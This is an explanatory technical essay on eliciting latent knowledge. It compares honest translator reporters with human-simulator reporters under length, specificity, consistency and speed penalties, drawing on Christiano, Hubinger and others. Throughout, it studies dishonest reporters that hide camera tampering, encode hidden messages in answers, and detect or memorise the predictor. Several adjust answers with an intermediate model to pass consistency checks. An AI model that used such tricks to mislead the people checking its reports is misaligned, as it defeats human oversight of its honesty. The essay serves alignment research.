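| Predictor | Reporter | Bits for the reporter | Bits for the predictor, given the reporter | Total |
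|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact law | translator | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Compact law | simulator | 100,000 | 200 | 100,200 |
| Messy | translator | 1,000,000 | 999,050,000 | 1,000,050,000 |
| Messy | simulator | 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,100,000 |

With the compact law, the credit reduces the simulator's lead from 900,000 bits to 899,800. The translator may also lose on running time, which the credit does not affect.

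In the Game of Life, a translator may not even get credit for the whole law. A glider in empty space uses only ten of the 18 entries that make up the rules. For instance, no cell in or around it ever has more than five live neighbours. The eight unused entries can take any values, so the glider travels exactly as people expect under at least 2^8 = 256 sets of rules. A reporter that answers questions only about such gliders works equally well with all 256, so it leaves at least eight of the law's 18 bits unspecified and gets at most ten bits of credit.

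With the messy predictor, the translator wins by 50,000 bits in the table, and it would win whenever more than 900,000 of its bits also helped to describe the predictor. A predictor far shorter than 10^9 bits could allow this, as long as it is longer than 900,000 bits.

But for the penalty to select the translator in this example, more than nine in ten of the translator's bits must help to describe the predictor. For a translator of 10^8 bits competing with the same simulator, the share would have to exceed 99.9%. Some of a translator's bits probably describe human conventions that the predictor does not use, such as whether a diamond in a doorway counts as being in the room, and these bits get no credit. If they alone outnumber the simulator's bits, the penalty selects the simulator however complicated the predictor is.

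### A simulator that recognises the law

Christiano and colleagues also describe a dishonest reporter that works with exactly one predictor, so no honest reporter can work with fewer. It stores a description of what the predictor is supposed to look like and checks the actual predictor against it before answering. It answers as a human simulator would if the two match, and outputs nonsense otherwise.

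The check can take very little compute because the reporter doesn't have to inspect the whole predictor each time. In the Life world, it could pick a random cell at a random step, count the live neighbours, apply the rules and compare the result with the cell's next state, which means reading ten cells. If an altered predictor got 1% of its cell updates wrong, twenty such checks before each answer would detect the alteration 18% of the time. That share of the answers would be nonsense, so people would reject the combination.

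Christiano and colleagues point out that a few random checks can easily make this reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than the honest one. For example, the honest reporter that answers questions about a glider in empty space works with all 256 sets of rules, but the checking reporter can reject any wrong set that changes what happens in a more crowded part of the grid.

At an exchange rate of 1, this trick doesn't help the simulator. It adds 200 bits to the simulator's length and saves 200 bits in describing the predictor, but the check also needs instructions. If these take 1,000 bits, the total is 101,200, slightly more than the ordinary simulator's 100,200 but still about a tenth of the translator's.

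Giving more weight to specificity does not give the translator the lowest total, because a simulator can memorise the law. Suppose developers count each unspecified bit of the predictor 10,000 times. The ordinary simulator's total rises to 2,100,000, while the translator's stays at 1,000,000 because it leaves nothing unspecified. The simulator that memorises the law also leaves nothing unspecified, so its total stays at 101,200.

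Memorising is much less of a threat when the predictor is messy. If the predictor's shortest description is 10^9 bits long, a simulator would need 10^9 bits to store it. The simulator could not use a 1,000-bit test to pick out the predictor instead, because "the smallest predictor that passes this test" would then describe it in little more than 1,000 bits.

This protection depends on measuring description length properly. If a network stores a separate copy of the 200-bit law for each of a million locations, a penalty that counts every copy would give its size as 200 million bits. A simulator could then store the law once, check the copies at random, and get credit for all 200 million bits. Experiments would be needed to show whether trained networks store a compact law so wastefully.

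### Do the starting conditions restore the credit?

To predict anything, a predictor needs a probability distribution over starting conditions as well as laws. This distribution must give a high probability to a room that contains people, and therefore to the particular arrangements of atoms that make up people. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is necessarily complex, since it includes all the predictor's information about human psychology. So perhaps no predictor of a world with people in it could be described in only 200 bits, and the translator could get much more credit than the counterexample allows.

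Christiano and colleagues answer that the human simulator gets the same extra credit. Both reporters fully specify how people answer questions, so they describe the human part of the predictor equally well. If this part takes 100,000 bits and the laws still take 200, the predictor now has 100,200 bits. The translator can get credit for all of them, which leaves its total at 1,000,000. The simulator gets credit for the 100,000 bits that describe people, so its total is still 100,200. Christiano and colleagues call this "treading water" and expect other ways of exploiting the overlap to end similarly.

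The translator has to make up its disadvantage from the rest of the predictor. In the best case for the translator, where it gets credit for the whole predictor, it wins if

translator's length < simulator's length + length of the predictor's non-human part

With these numbers, the non-human part must be longer than 900,000 bits. The laws are far too short for that, but the starting conditions include buildings, furniture, machines and diamonds as well as people. People know only roughly how most of these objects are arranged. If a predictor has to record what a vault or a diamond looks like atom by atom, it needs much the same patterns as the translator. The simulator contains only the human idea of a vault, so it would get little credit for those patterns. This seems the most promising defense of the penalty, although the objects would still have to account for nearly all of the translator's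 length.

In principle, a predictor could avoid storing any of these patterns by starting from much simpler conditions and letting the laws produce people, who would then build the vaults. Christiano and colleagues mention that people could arise from a short description through evolution or some other learning process inside the predictor. They suspect that such cases belong with the separate problem of predictors that do their own learning. No usable predictor could replay the history of life for each forecast. One running on real hardware would probably store many of the results, which would lengthen its description. The counterexample is therefore more convincing as an objection to a guarantee than as a forecast about actual systems.

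Christiano and colleagues do not think the starting conditions make the penalty work, but write that "the question isn't completely settled". They also consider shortening the translator itself by using human beliefs to fill in parts of it, which might work best precisely when the predictor is simple.

They would still use the specificity credit if they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, including one that combines specificity, length and running time, and treat an action as problematic if any reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that performs well in training and then goes wrong has most likely started to imitate people, so a warning that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. The penalty then has to produce the translator in only one reporter. This reasoning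 fails if developers reward reporters for giving alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

### Rewarding dependence on the predictor's state

The specificity credit rewards a reporter for depending on how the predictor is built. Many entrants to the prize contest wanted to reward the reporter for depending on the predictor's state (the values of its variables in a given situation). One way to do this is to measure how much the reporter's answers change when the state changes. Another is to measure how hard the answers are to predict.

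The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is the simulator mentioned earlier that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose the video shows a diamond on its pedestal, and a person watching it would put the chance of a theft behind a screen at 1%. The simulator reads the last two digits of some variable unrelated to the diamond. If they are 00, it describes a world in which the diamond is gone, and otherwise one in which it is safe. Its answers therefore depend on the predictor's state and vary between identical videos. But if a thief has taken the diamond and the digits are 57, the simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

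This hardly affects the simulator's training loss. People are nearly certain of the answers to the training questions, so a random choice among the worlds they consider possible seldom changes the answer. This also needs few extra bits, since pointing to one variable out of 10^13 takes 44 bits, compared with a lead of about 900,000 bits in the example above. A compact law doesn't limit the supply of random numbers, because a predictor with a 200-bit description can still have trillions of variables.

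One entry tried to reward only the right kind of dependence on the predictor. It measured how the reporter's answers respond to small changes in the predictor's probability distribution, removed the part of that response that also affects the predicted video, and rewarded the rest. Its designers argued that the random-seed trick would fail because their reporter receives the whole distribution instead of one sampled world, and randomly altering its answers would increase its loss. But they conceded that the predictor might contain a model of what a person would say about any given video, separate from its forecast of the video. A dishonest reporter could consult that model, and the measure would count this as the right kind of dependence.

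Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The simulator could earn this reward by hiding messages about that state in its answers. It could encode them in its choice of wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. Random variation in the answers would not be enough, because the second AI might find it too hard to infer the state from them.

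Developers could make this harder by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The simulator would then have to encode its message by choosing an entire believable world, for example by varying what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers could leave out questions that are obviously unrelated to the task, but wherever people think tampering is possible, the video leaves a good deal undetermined, including whether tampering has occurred. The center does not know whether a reporter could always encode information efficiently in this way. It treated this as a substantial additional assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that would fail only under this assumption. Proposals that the random-seed trick defeated received honourable mentions.

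Two entries targeted the simulator that memorises the predictor. Removing its check would leave an ordinary simulator that works almost everywhere, so they proposed penalising any reporter that developers could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. Scrambling would defeat this proposal, as it does the similar one described earlier, because nobody could find the check and remove it. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that a program could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could do anything with it except run it. The center thinks much weaker scrambling would be enough.

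To reduce the translator's disadvantage, another group of entrants proposed training a series of gradually more capable predictors and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. The translator might be the simplest reporter for an early, crude predictor, and updating it for each later predictor might require a smaller change than switching to imitating people.

The center replies that a predictor can acquire a completely new way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor that models gliders might start averaging its forecasts with those of a second model that follows individual cells. The second model may have very little influence at first, and its rules take only 18 bits. But an honest reporter needs a complete translation from cells to human concepts as soon as any of its answers depend on that model. If this translation is longer than a human simulator, the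 smaller update is to keep translating the glider model honestly and simulate a human for the cell model. The reporter would then be honest only about the facts that the glider model represented.

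## Using human beliefs as a consistency test

The specificity credit closely follows an earlier method, in which the bits of an honest reporter help to describe people rather than the whole predictor. Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, considers a network that is given a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers after watching what happened. If someone later blackmails Alice and hides it well, people would answer questions about her wrongly. If the network has learned to predict their answers, its own answers will conceal the blackmail, even if its forecasts take the blackmail into account.

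### Two maps from one world model

Hubinger worked with Christiano on the method's weaknesses, and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) describes the method more precisely. The network's world model serves as the predictor. It turns the video into basic statements about the world, and a deduction step derives further statements from them. A final map turns the deduced statements into an answer.

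The *honest map* is a direct translator. It translates the question into the network's internal language, finds the statement that answers it, and translates that statement back into words. The *mimicking map* is a human simulator that uses the world model's model of people. It treats the question as an uninterpreted string of characters and looks for a deduced statement of the form "the person answers A to question Q".

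The mimicking map can be very short because it reuses the model of people that the network needs anyway. It only has to point to where the network predicts people's answers. The honest map needs rules that connect words to internal statements, and much of the meaning of natural language is detail that doesn't compress.

A world model that predicts what people say must contain a good deal of information about language, and Hubinger thinks it very plausible that an honest map could also reuse enough of it to be as simple as the mimicking map. But there are cases where it could not. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words. If it represents human reasoning at a higher level, it also has to represent human mistakes. The simplest way to reuse this representation is to copy the mistakes along with everything else, which makes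 the honest map behave like the mimicking map.

### Making the honest map pay for itself

In Christiano's example, the world model takes a trillion bits (N), the honest map takes 10,000 and the mimicking map takes 1,000. A length penalty therefore favors the mimicking network, at N + 1,000 bits, over the honest one, at N + 10,000. The honest network is longer because it describes language twice, once in the honest map and once in its model of the people who speak it. Christiano proposes describing language first and then inferring part of the human model from that description.

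The network has two outputs, or *heads*, one for each map, and training fills in its parameters in two stages. The first stage fixes both maps and part of the world model, but leaves out whatever determines how people answer questions. The second stage repeatedly fills in the rest at random until the two heads agree on every question in the training set. The training set must contain only questions that people answer correctly, so that an accurate human model makes the heads agree.

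The saving comes from the link between bits and probability. A random process produces any particular string of *n* bits with probability 2^−*n*. If only one random human model in 2^10,000 makes the heads agree, throwing away the others makes each remaining model 2^10,000 times more probable, which is equivalent to taking 10,000 bits off its description. If the first stage contains half of the world model, the count is:

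first stage = N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000

second stage = N/2 − 10,000

total = N + 1,000

This is exactly what the mimicking network costs.

An ordinary program could get the same saving by storing only the first stage and searching for the second whenever it runs, but it would be far too slow. The two-stage method does the search during training instead. Searching by drawing human models at random would be impractical, so Christiano proposes to approximate the search by alternating small gradient steps on the two sets of parameters. Developers already train pairs of competing networks in a similar way.

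Hubinger works out what has to be true for the method to succeed in general. Write K for description length, *H* for the correct human model and *S* for the number of bits that the agreement test saves. The two candidates then cost:

two-headed network = K(rest of world model) + K(mimicking map) + K(honest map) + K(*H*) − *S*

mimicking network = K(rest of world model) + K(mimicking map) + K(*H*)

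The two-headed network is no longer than its rival if *S* is at least K(honest map). The shortest human model that passes the test is also the most probable one, so its length gives an estimate of *S*. The condition is therefore roughly:

K(honest map) ≤ the smallest K(*H*′) among human models *H*′ that make the two heads agree

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the saving, because every other human model that passes the test makes agreement more likely and so less informative. Hubinger reports a conjecture that the estimate is off by at most a constant factor.

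The two sides may be about equal, because a simulated person who answers correctly in ordinary language needs the same knowledge of what words mean as the honest map. But the right-hand side can't be much larger than the left, because the second stage could always make the heads agree by installing a copy of the honest map inside the simulated person, which takes about K(honest map) bits. Christiano concludes that the method can at best remove the mimicking map's advantage.

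To give the honest map a small advantage, Christiano adds some questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong but a more careful process, using extra recordings and AI assistants, gets right. The first head has to match the careful labels on these questions, while the agreement test still uses only the easy questions. Suppose imitating the ordinary labeller takes 1,000 bits and imitating the careful process takes 2,000.

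| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | imitates ordinary labeller | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| honest | imitates careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| honest | honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| imitates careful process | imitates careful process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| imitates careful process | imitates ordinary labeller | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over N + 1,000 |

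A network whose first head imitates the ordinary labeller doesn't fit the new labels, so it isn't in the table. The pair with an honest first head has the lowest total. This result depends on several assumptions that Christiano calls "somewhat-heroic", including that the careful and ordinary processes agree on easy questions so routinely that their agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits.

The method also needs a human model with many bits to save. If the world model consisted of a 200-bit law that produced people by itself, the second stage could never save more than 200 bits, far short of the 10,000 bits the honest map requires. Christiano mentions a related exception, in which the world model follows physics from the big bang until creatures with language evolve. Random worlds of this kind might produce correct language much more often than random bits would, so agreement would save less.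 Christiano thinks such cases would be fine if the method were combined with iterated amplification, a scheme in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems, but doesn't explain why.

### How a mimicking network can win the bits back

The agreement test rewards more than honesty. *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022), a later explanation of the method, describes it in terms of probabilities. If a first stage *a* and a second stage *b* originally have joint probability p(*a*, *b*), the test raises this to:

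p(*a*, *b*) / p(heads agree | *a*)

A first stage therefore gains whenever it makes agreement unlikely but still possible. Because it shapes both heads, it can make them agree exactly when the second stage has a chosen property. The honest network uses the property "people in this world model use language correctly". A mimicking network can use any other property that takes few bits to state and that few second stages have.

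For instance, a mimicking network could require the second stage to predict the training data. Because the test runs on the training inputs, the network can leave its whole world model to the second stage and make the heads agree only if this model predicts the second half of each training video from the first half. This requirement is short, and hardly any random world model meets it, so it might save most of the trillion bits, including those that describe how people use language. An honest network could impose the same requirement, but its own agreement test would then save almost no additional bits, and it would still need bits to specify the honest map.

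Hubinger thinks this attack is probably the most damaging one for the original proposal, and responds by running the test on all possible inputs instead of the training set. In practice, developers might train an adversary to look for inputs where the heads disagree. A mimicking network that ran the test only on real videos would then have to specify which videos are real, which probably takes about as many bits as a world model.

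The mimicking network may be able to pick out real data with fewer bits. Suppose the training set contains documents with someone's cryptographic signature, which anyone can check but only the signer can produce. The network could require correct predictions only for documents with a valid signature. If the adversary can copy signed documents from the training set but cannot forge new ones, this requirement applies to real human writing and avoids many of the bits needed to describe language. Keeping the training set away from the adversary would prevent this shortcut, but Hubinger doubts that anyone could train a useful adversary that way.

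A mimicking network can also use no data and instead require its world model to be logically consistent. The honest network can match this by requiring both consistency and agreement, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose consistency alone fixes 3,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. The agreement test then saves only the other 7,000, and the honest network ends up 3,000 bits longer than the mimicking network. Hubinger calls this the composition problem, and it arises because the honest map belongs to the first stage, where it cannot benefit from the consistency requirement. Using more stages might fix this, though Hubinger has not shown that it would. The network would apply the consistency requirement first, then specify the honest map, and test for agreement last.

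The choice of penalty also matters. The calculation assumes that any part of the network can go in either stage without increasing the penalty, which isn't true under weight decay. A single weight of 2 has a squared penalty of 4, whereas two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2. Weight decay therefore favors splitting each computation evenly between the stages, but the honest construction needs the human model to be entirely in the second. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would not have this effect, since it would be 2 in both cases. Hubinger calls this the bit-splitting problem and has no satisfactory solution, but suggests looking for networks that can grow during training and are penalized in proportion to their size.

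### People who understand nothing

Testing on all inputs causes a new difficulty. Some of these inputs show thefts that would fool anyone, and there the honest map and an accurate human model ought to disagree. The honest network therefore needs an extra check that excuses disagreement whenever people could not be expected to understand what is going on. With this check, the condition becomes:

K(honest map) + K(check) ≤ the smallest K(*H*′) among human models *H*′ that make the heads agree wherever the check requires it

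The human model isn't a reliable guide to what people can understand, because the second stage supplies that model and could supply a person with, as Hubinger puts it, rocks for brains. This person would understand nothing, so the check would discount every disagreement and the test would always pass.

A model of such a person cannot predict the training answers, so training would never select it. It still ruins the method, because the saving depends on how rarely a random second stage passes the agreement test, which doesn't involve the training answers. If 50 bits are enough to describe someone who understands nothing, at least one random human model in about 2^50 passes. Including the honest map therefore adds 10,000 bits to the network's description and saves at most about 50.

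Hubinger regards this problem as basically fatal to the version that tests all inputs, just as the data-prediction trick seems fatal to the original. The best hope is a check that doesn't refer to the human model, such as a short description of basic facts that people judge reliably. Hubinger thinks such a description may not be very hard to find, but doesn't give one.

Another way to make agreement easier is to model people who avoid difficult situations. Nobody in the training data lives for a million years, and describing how someone that old would answer questions would take many bits. Describing people who never choose to live that long takes far fewer. A model of such people fits the training data and makes the heads agree, because the difficult questions never come up, but it gives the network false beliefs about what people might do.

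Christiano proposes to prevent this by treating the honest head's answers as fixed when training adjusts the parameters to make the heads agree. This removes the incentive to simplify the world so that all questions have simple answers. Christiano was uneasy about the change because it makes the method more promising but much harder to analyze. Hubinger later expressed it as a random sampling procedure and calculated that it improves the honest network's position against such tricks by a factor of two. Some events may be so complicated that a factor of two is not enough.

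Even a complete repair would address only borrowing, not a simulator that has its own human model and is still shorter than the translator.

### Letting a few facts pick the translation

Christiano and colleagues also suggest using the two-stage method to shorten the translator itself. Training would directly optimise only part of the reporter. The rest would be whatever makes the reporter's answers consistent with what people already believe. The first part's score would depend on how well the completed reporter answers questions.

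Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. A person can't say which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, but knows that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle. The reporter could specify a broad family of functions from quarks to yes-or-no answers and search it for one that fits these facts. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds. Everything else people know about diamonds then tests whether the search found the right function. A human simulator can't be specified with so few facts, because it needs all the beliefs that affect people's answers.

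Consistency here means roughly that the reporter's answers show the patterns people expect. For example, people expect a block to be in the same place a moment later, so the reporter should usually give the same location for both times. Many human beliefs are vaguer. Someone may know only that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability is between 0.2 and 0.6. People are also wrong about some patterns. Christiano and colleagues leave the exact test open because they don't think specifying it is the main obstacle.

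The Game of Life shows how much a short law can contribute to the search. A person could describe the glider as a small object that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A program that runs the rules on all 512 possible patterns in a 3-by-3 square finds exactly 16 that behave this way in empty space, and all of them are gliders (four phases for each of four directions of travel). The reporter doesn't have to store any of these patterns, because the rules and the description of the movement determine them.

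So the idea should help most when the predictor is short. With a compact law, the specificity credit can give back almost no bits, but a compact law also suggests that a long translator contains little independent information, since so much about a diamond or a glider follows from the law. In the earlier example, the translator took 1,000,000 bits and the simulator 100,000. If the family took 30,000 bits and the facts another 20,000, the reporter and the law together would take 50,200 bits, compared with 100,200 for the simulator and the law. The reporter would be shorter than the simulator whenever the family and the facts took less than 100,000 bits in total, as long as the simulator could not be shortened in the same way.

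Some parts of the translator will not shrink, because human conventions about borderline cases don't follow from any physical law. The reporter has to include those conventions among its facts or leave the borderline cases undecided. The search can also become impossibly large. The Caterpillar fits in a box of about 1.4 billion cells, so there are about 2^1,400,000,000 patterns to try, even though its speed and size take only a few dozen bits to state. Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter would need to search only once, before seeing any particular situation, so the search would not slow down each answer. But training would still need a much better method than trying every pattern.

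### Keeping the simulator out of the family

The main difficulty is that a human simulator would pass the same consistency test. People believe that diamonds are hard, so a reporter that reproduces human conclusions also describes diamonds as hard. If the family contains both the simulator and the translator, the search may return the simulator. The choice of family, or a preference among its members, therefore has to rule out the simulator.

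That is close to the original problem, since a simple rule that excludes simulators would itself be the regularizer developers are looking for. The new method has the advantage that training could discover the rule, so nobody would have to design it by hand. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth trying, but say it is unclear whether a suitable family exists, so the method gives little assurance that the problem can be solved. It would not be enough to exclude every function that another model could easily adapt to predict human answers, because the Alignment Research Center's scrambled simulator would remain in the family.

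A more ambitious approach is to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose people expect that if a diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it will still be there after 11. The predictor might represent these two facts with two strongly connected neurons. A translator that reads both neurons gives consistent answers because of that connection, whereas a human simulator gives consistent answers because it searches for a story that makes sense to people and reports it.

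Training could search for a reporter together with an explanation of why its answers are consistent, and prefer simple explanations. The hope is that the translator's explanation consists of a few local facts about the predictor, whereas the simulator's has to cover both the patterns in the video and how human inference turns them into a consistent story. Training could also penalise explanations that depend on the reporter's computation instead of the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach than any other, but they had no definition of an explanation that an algorithm could use.

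### Comparing answers across inputs

Checking for consistency could also make imitation require more computation. A simulator can treat each input separately and give whatever answer would convince someone who saw only that input, but its answers may be inconsistent when developers compare them across many inputs. For example, tampering might be obvious in one action sequence and invisible in another that is nearly identical. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious.

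A result in complexity theory gives some reason for hope. A single witness with enough computing power can work out the most convincing reply to each of a judge's questions. Two witnesses in separate rooms have a much harder task, because their replies have to match and neither knows what the judge asked the other. In general, even exponential time is not enough to find replies that will always be consistent. A reporter is in a similar position if it answers about one input without knowing which other inputs the developers will compare it with, so telling the truth might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

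In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will steal the SmartVault's diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Across the action sequences under consideration, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some action sequences contain a clue to tampering, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera feed. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns a 49% chance to tampering when the clue is present. People can notice the clue but don't know what it means, so they still put the chance at 1%. Both the predictor and people assign a 1% chance to a successful defence. Given the clue, the diamond therefore has about a 50% chance of looking safe according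 to the predictor, but only about 2% according to people.

The developers sample many futures with the clue and ask the reporter whether anyone tampered with the camera and whether the diamond is safe in each one. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of futures and a safe diamond in 1%. It reports both in about 0.5%, the product of those rates, so the two events look independent.

The human simulator reasons from the video. Whenever the diamond looks safe, a person has two equally likely explanations, and each makes the other unnecessary. The simulator therefore divides the 50% of futures in which the diamond looks safe about equally, and reports tampering in 25% and a safe diamond in 25%. If the two events were independent, both would occur together in about 6% of futures. The simulator reports both in only about 0.25%. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, but that is the share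 among futures in which the diamond looks safe, and only half of the futures are of this kind.)

People can use this test without understanding the clue. The developers can see that the diamond looks safe far more often than people expected, so they can infer that a simulator's answers would show a negative correlation between tampering and safety, and penalise that correlation. If people instead overestimate how often the diamond will look safe, a simulator's answers would show a positive correlation, and the developers would penalise that. The two events might not actually be independent, for example because the vault has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's.

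### Cheating with an intermediate model

A dishonest reporter can start from the simulator's answers and adjust them to remove the suspicious correlations. In the example, it could report tampering in 30% of futures, a safe diamond in 30%, and both in 10%. The diamond would still look safe in 30 + 30 − 10 = 50% of futures, as the predictor expects. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in 9% of futures, so the correlation is now slightly positive. The answers pass the test, although the diamond is actually safe in only 1% of these futures.

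To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter must know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. The obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on several inputs that contain the clue. For a compact law with expensive consequences, this takes a lot of computation, and honest translation might well take less.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could use a third model, larger than the human one but far smaller than the predictor. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. If running a model takes a number of steps proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take about 2 × 10^6 × N steps. A translator that reads only one in a thousand of the predictor's variables takes 10^9 × N steps, or 500 times as many. Where the intermediate model and the human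 model disagree, the human model is probably wrong, so the reporter can find which correlations to hide by comparing these two models, without running the predictor.

One objection is that a model only twice the size of the human model would lack most of the predictor's knowledge. It might represent how repeated memory access corrupts a camera feed but not a more unusual attack that only the full predictor can represent. On inputs with the more unusual attack, the cheating reporter would not make the needed adjustments and would fail the test. If the developers gave the test enough weight, training would favor the translator.

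Defenders of the counterexample answer that the cheating reporter needs only a rough idea of how wrong people are. The correlations that stand out most come from the largest gaps between the predictor's probabilities and the human ones, and a slightly better model is likely to find many of those. The cheating reporter would then do a little worse on consistency and much better on speed. This answer is plausible if small improvements to a model correct the largest errors first. It is weaker if the important surprises come from following the exact laws for a long time, since perhaps no small model can anticipate them.

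Even if consistency had absolute priority over speed and length, a dishonest reporter could score better on it than a direct translator. People are wrong about some of the patterns they expect to see, and the reporter can reproduce those errors, while the translator does not. The reporter can also push its correlations past zero in the direction people find reassuring, as in the 30% example.

The dishonest reporter could instead use the intermediate model on easy inputs and translate honestly on hard ones. Developers might accept that, because the reporter would contain a working translator. But the reporter would have to use little compute to identify which inputs the intermediate model can fully handle, and the many sampled inputs it compares would probably include some hard ones anyway.

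Christiano and colleagues expect that some cheating strategy can pass any given set of checks, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They consider the argument that cheating is also fast "very far from watertight", and think there may well be a check that honest translation can pass with much less computation than cheating. They have no general method for producing such checks. If they had to train a reporter at short notice, they would ask highly skilled labellers to devise them case by case.

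## Levin's cost: trading program length against running time

When one reporter is longer and the other slower, a penalty on both program length and running time has to convert running time into bits. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed adding one bit for every doubling of the running time, which leaves developers no time limit or weight to choose.

### Universal search

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines Levin's measure alongside Kolmogorov complexity. For a string *x*, and programs *p* that print *x* on some fixed universal computer:

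K(*x*) = the smallest value of length(*p*)

Kt(*x*) = the smallest value of length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*)

The same sum gives the cost of a reporter, where length is the number of bits in the reporter and time is the number of steps it takes to answer a question.

The logarithm comes from *universal search*, a method for solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of length *l* a share 2^−*l* of the computing time, and stops at the first correct output. A 20-bit program gets about one step in a million. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps, or 2^30, where the exponent is 20 bits for the program's length plus 10 for its running time. Levin's cost is therefore the logarithm of the time universal search takes to finish running a program, and adding one bit to the program's length delays the search as much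 as doubling its running time.

Universal search is, up to a constant factor, the fastest way to invert any function that is quick to evaluate. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives the factor as 2^*l*, where *l* is the length in bits of the program being searched for. For a reporter of a million bits, the factor is 2^1,000,000. Nobody could train a reporter this way, so universal search is useful here only for understanding what Levin's cost measures.

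*Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* gives another reason for the logarithm: it keeps the time term small for polynomial-time computations. Kt is also computable, unlike K. A program that stores *x* and prints it has a Kt value barely above the length of *x*, so a search for the minimum can abandon any program that has run too long to do better.

### Speed priors

A *speed prior* turns this kind of cost into a probability distribution that gives little weight to strings that take long to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2000. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared it with a variant built directly on Levin's cost. If *t* is the time that program *p* takes to print *x*, the two priors are

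S_Kt(*x*) = sum of 2^(−|*p*|) / *t* over all programs *p* that print *x*

S_Fast(*x*) ≈ sum of 2^(−2|*p*|) / *t* over the same programs

where |*p*| is the length of *p* and ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. S_Fast is Schmidhuber's. Its definition runs programs in phases, and phase *i* gives each program of length up to *i* a total of 2^(*i* − |*p*|) steps. A program therefore first finishes in phase |*p*| + log₂ *t*, rounded up. Each phase has half the weight of the one before, which contributes 2^(−|*p*|) / *t*, and the definition then multiplies by 2^(−|*p*|) again.

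Despite its name, Schmidhuber's prior penalizes running time less, relative to program length, than Levin's cost does. A program that is one bit shorter can run twice as long under S_Kt, or four times as long under S_Fast, and keep the same weight.

Filan and colleagues asked how well each prior predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. Suppose a predictor that knows the true distribution has an expected loss of *L* over *n* symbols. If a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate that distribution, the extra loss from predicting with S_Kt is at most

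2*D* + 2√(*LD*), where *D* grows no faster than log *n*

For a deterministic sequence, *L* is zero, so the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically. S_Fast does equally well on deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. On random sequences, counting the length twice adds the sequence's entropy to *D*. This entropy can grow in proportion to *n*, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast fails to match S_Kt there, but left the question open.

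The Game of Life is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, so a predictor using either prior would learn its rules from a record of the cells after few mistakes. For a grid of a million cells over a thousand steps, the rules take 18 bits, the starting grid takes at most a million, and the time penalty for a billion cell updates adds only 30. Listing every cell at every step would take a billion bits. Levin's time penalty therefore does almost nothing to discourage the use of a predictor built on a compact law. It would matter for a law whose consequences took exponentially long to compute. If deriving *n* yes-or-no observations took 2^*n* steps, the time penalty alone would be *n* bits, the same number needed to store the observations.

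Computing the priors is much harder than using them on paper:

| Prior | Time to approximate, any sequence | Time on a sequence computable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | exponential | polynomial |
| S_Kt | doubly exponential | exponential |

Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely on every sequence. If one could, a polynomial-time program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the next symbol to which the prior assigned lower probability. The prior would then be wrong about every symbol, which contradicts the loss bound that it makes only logarithmically many mistakes on such a sequence.

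### Short descriptions with long derivations

The consequences of a compact law can have what Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls *logical depth*. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Any faster account of the object's origin must then include *s* bits of arbitrary assumptions. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe logical depth as the least time in which a program that cannot be compressed by *s* bits produces the object.

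A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and just copies it out. Deep objects lie between these extremes and carry evidence of a long history. Bennett's example is a one-dimensional cellular automaton that starts in a simple state and grows steadily deeper as it runs. After a very long time, the traces of its history fade and its state becomes shallow again, so a compact law does not always produce deep states.

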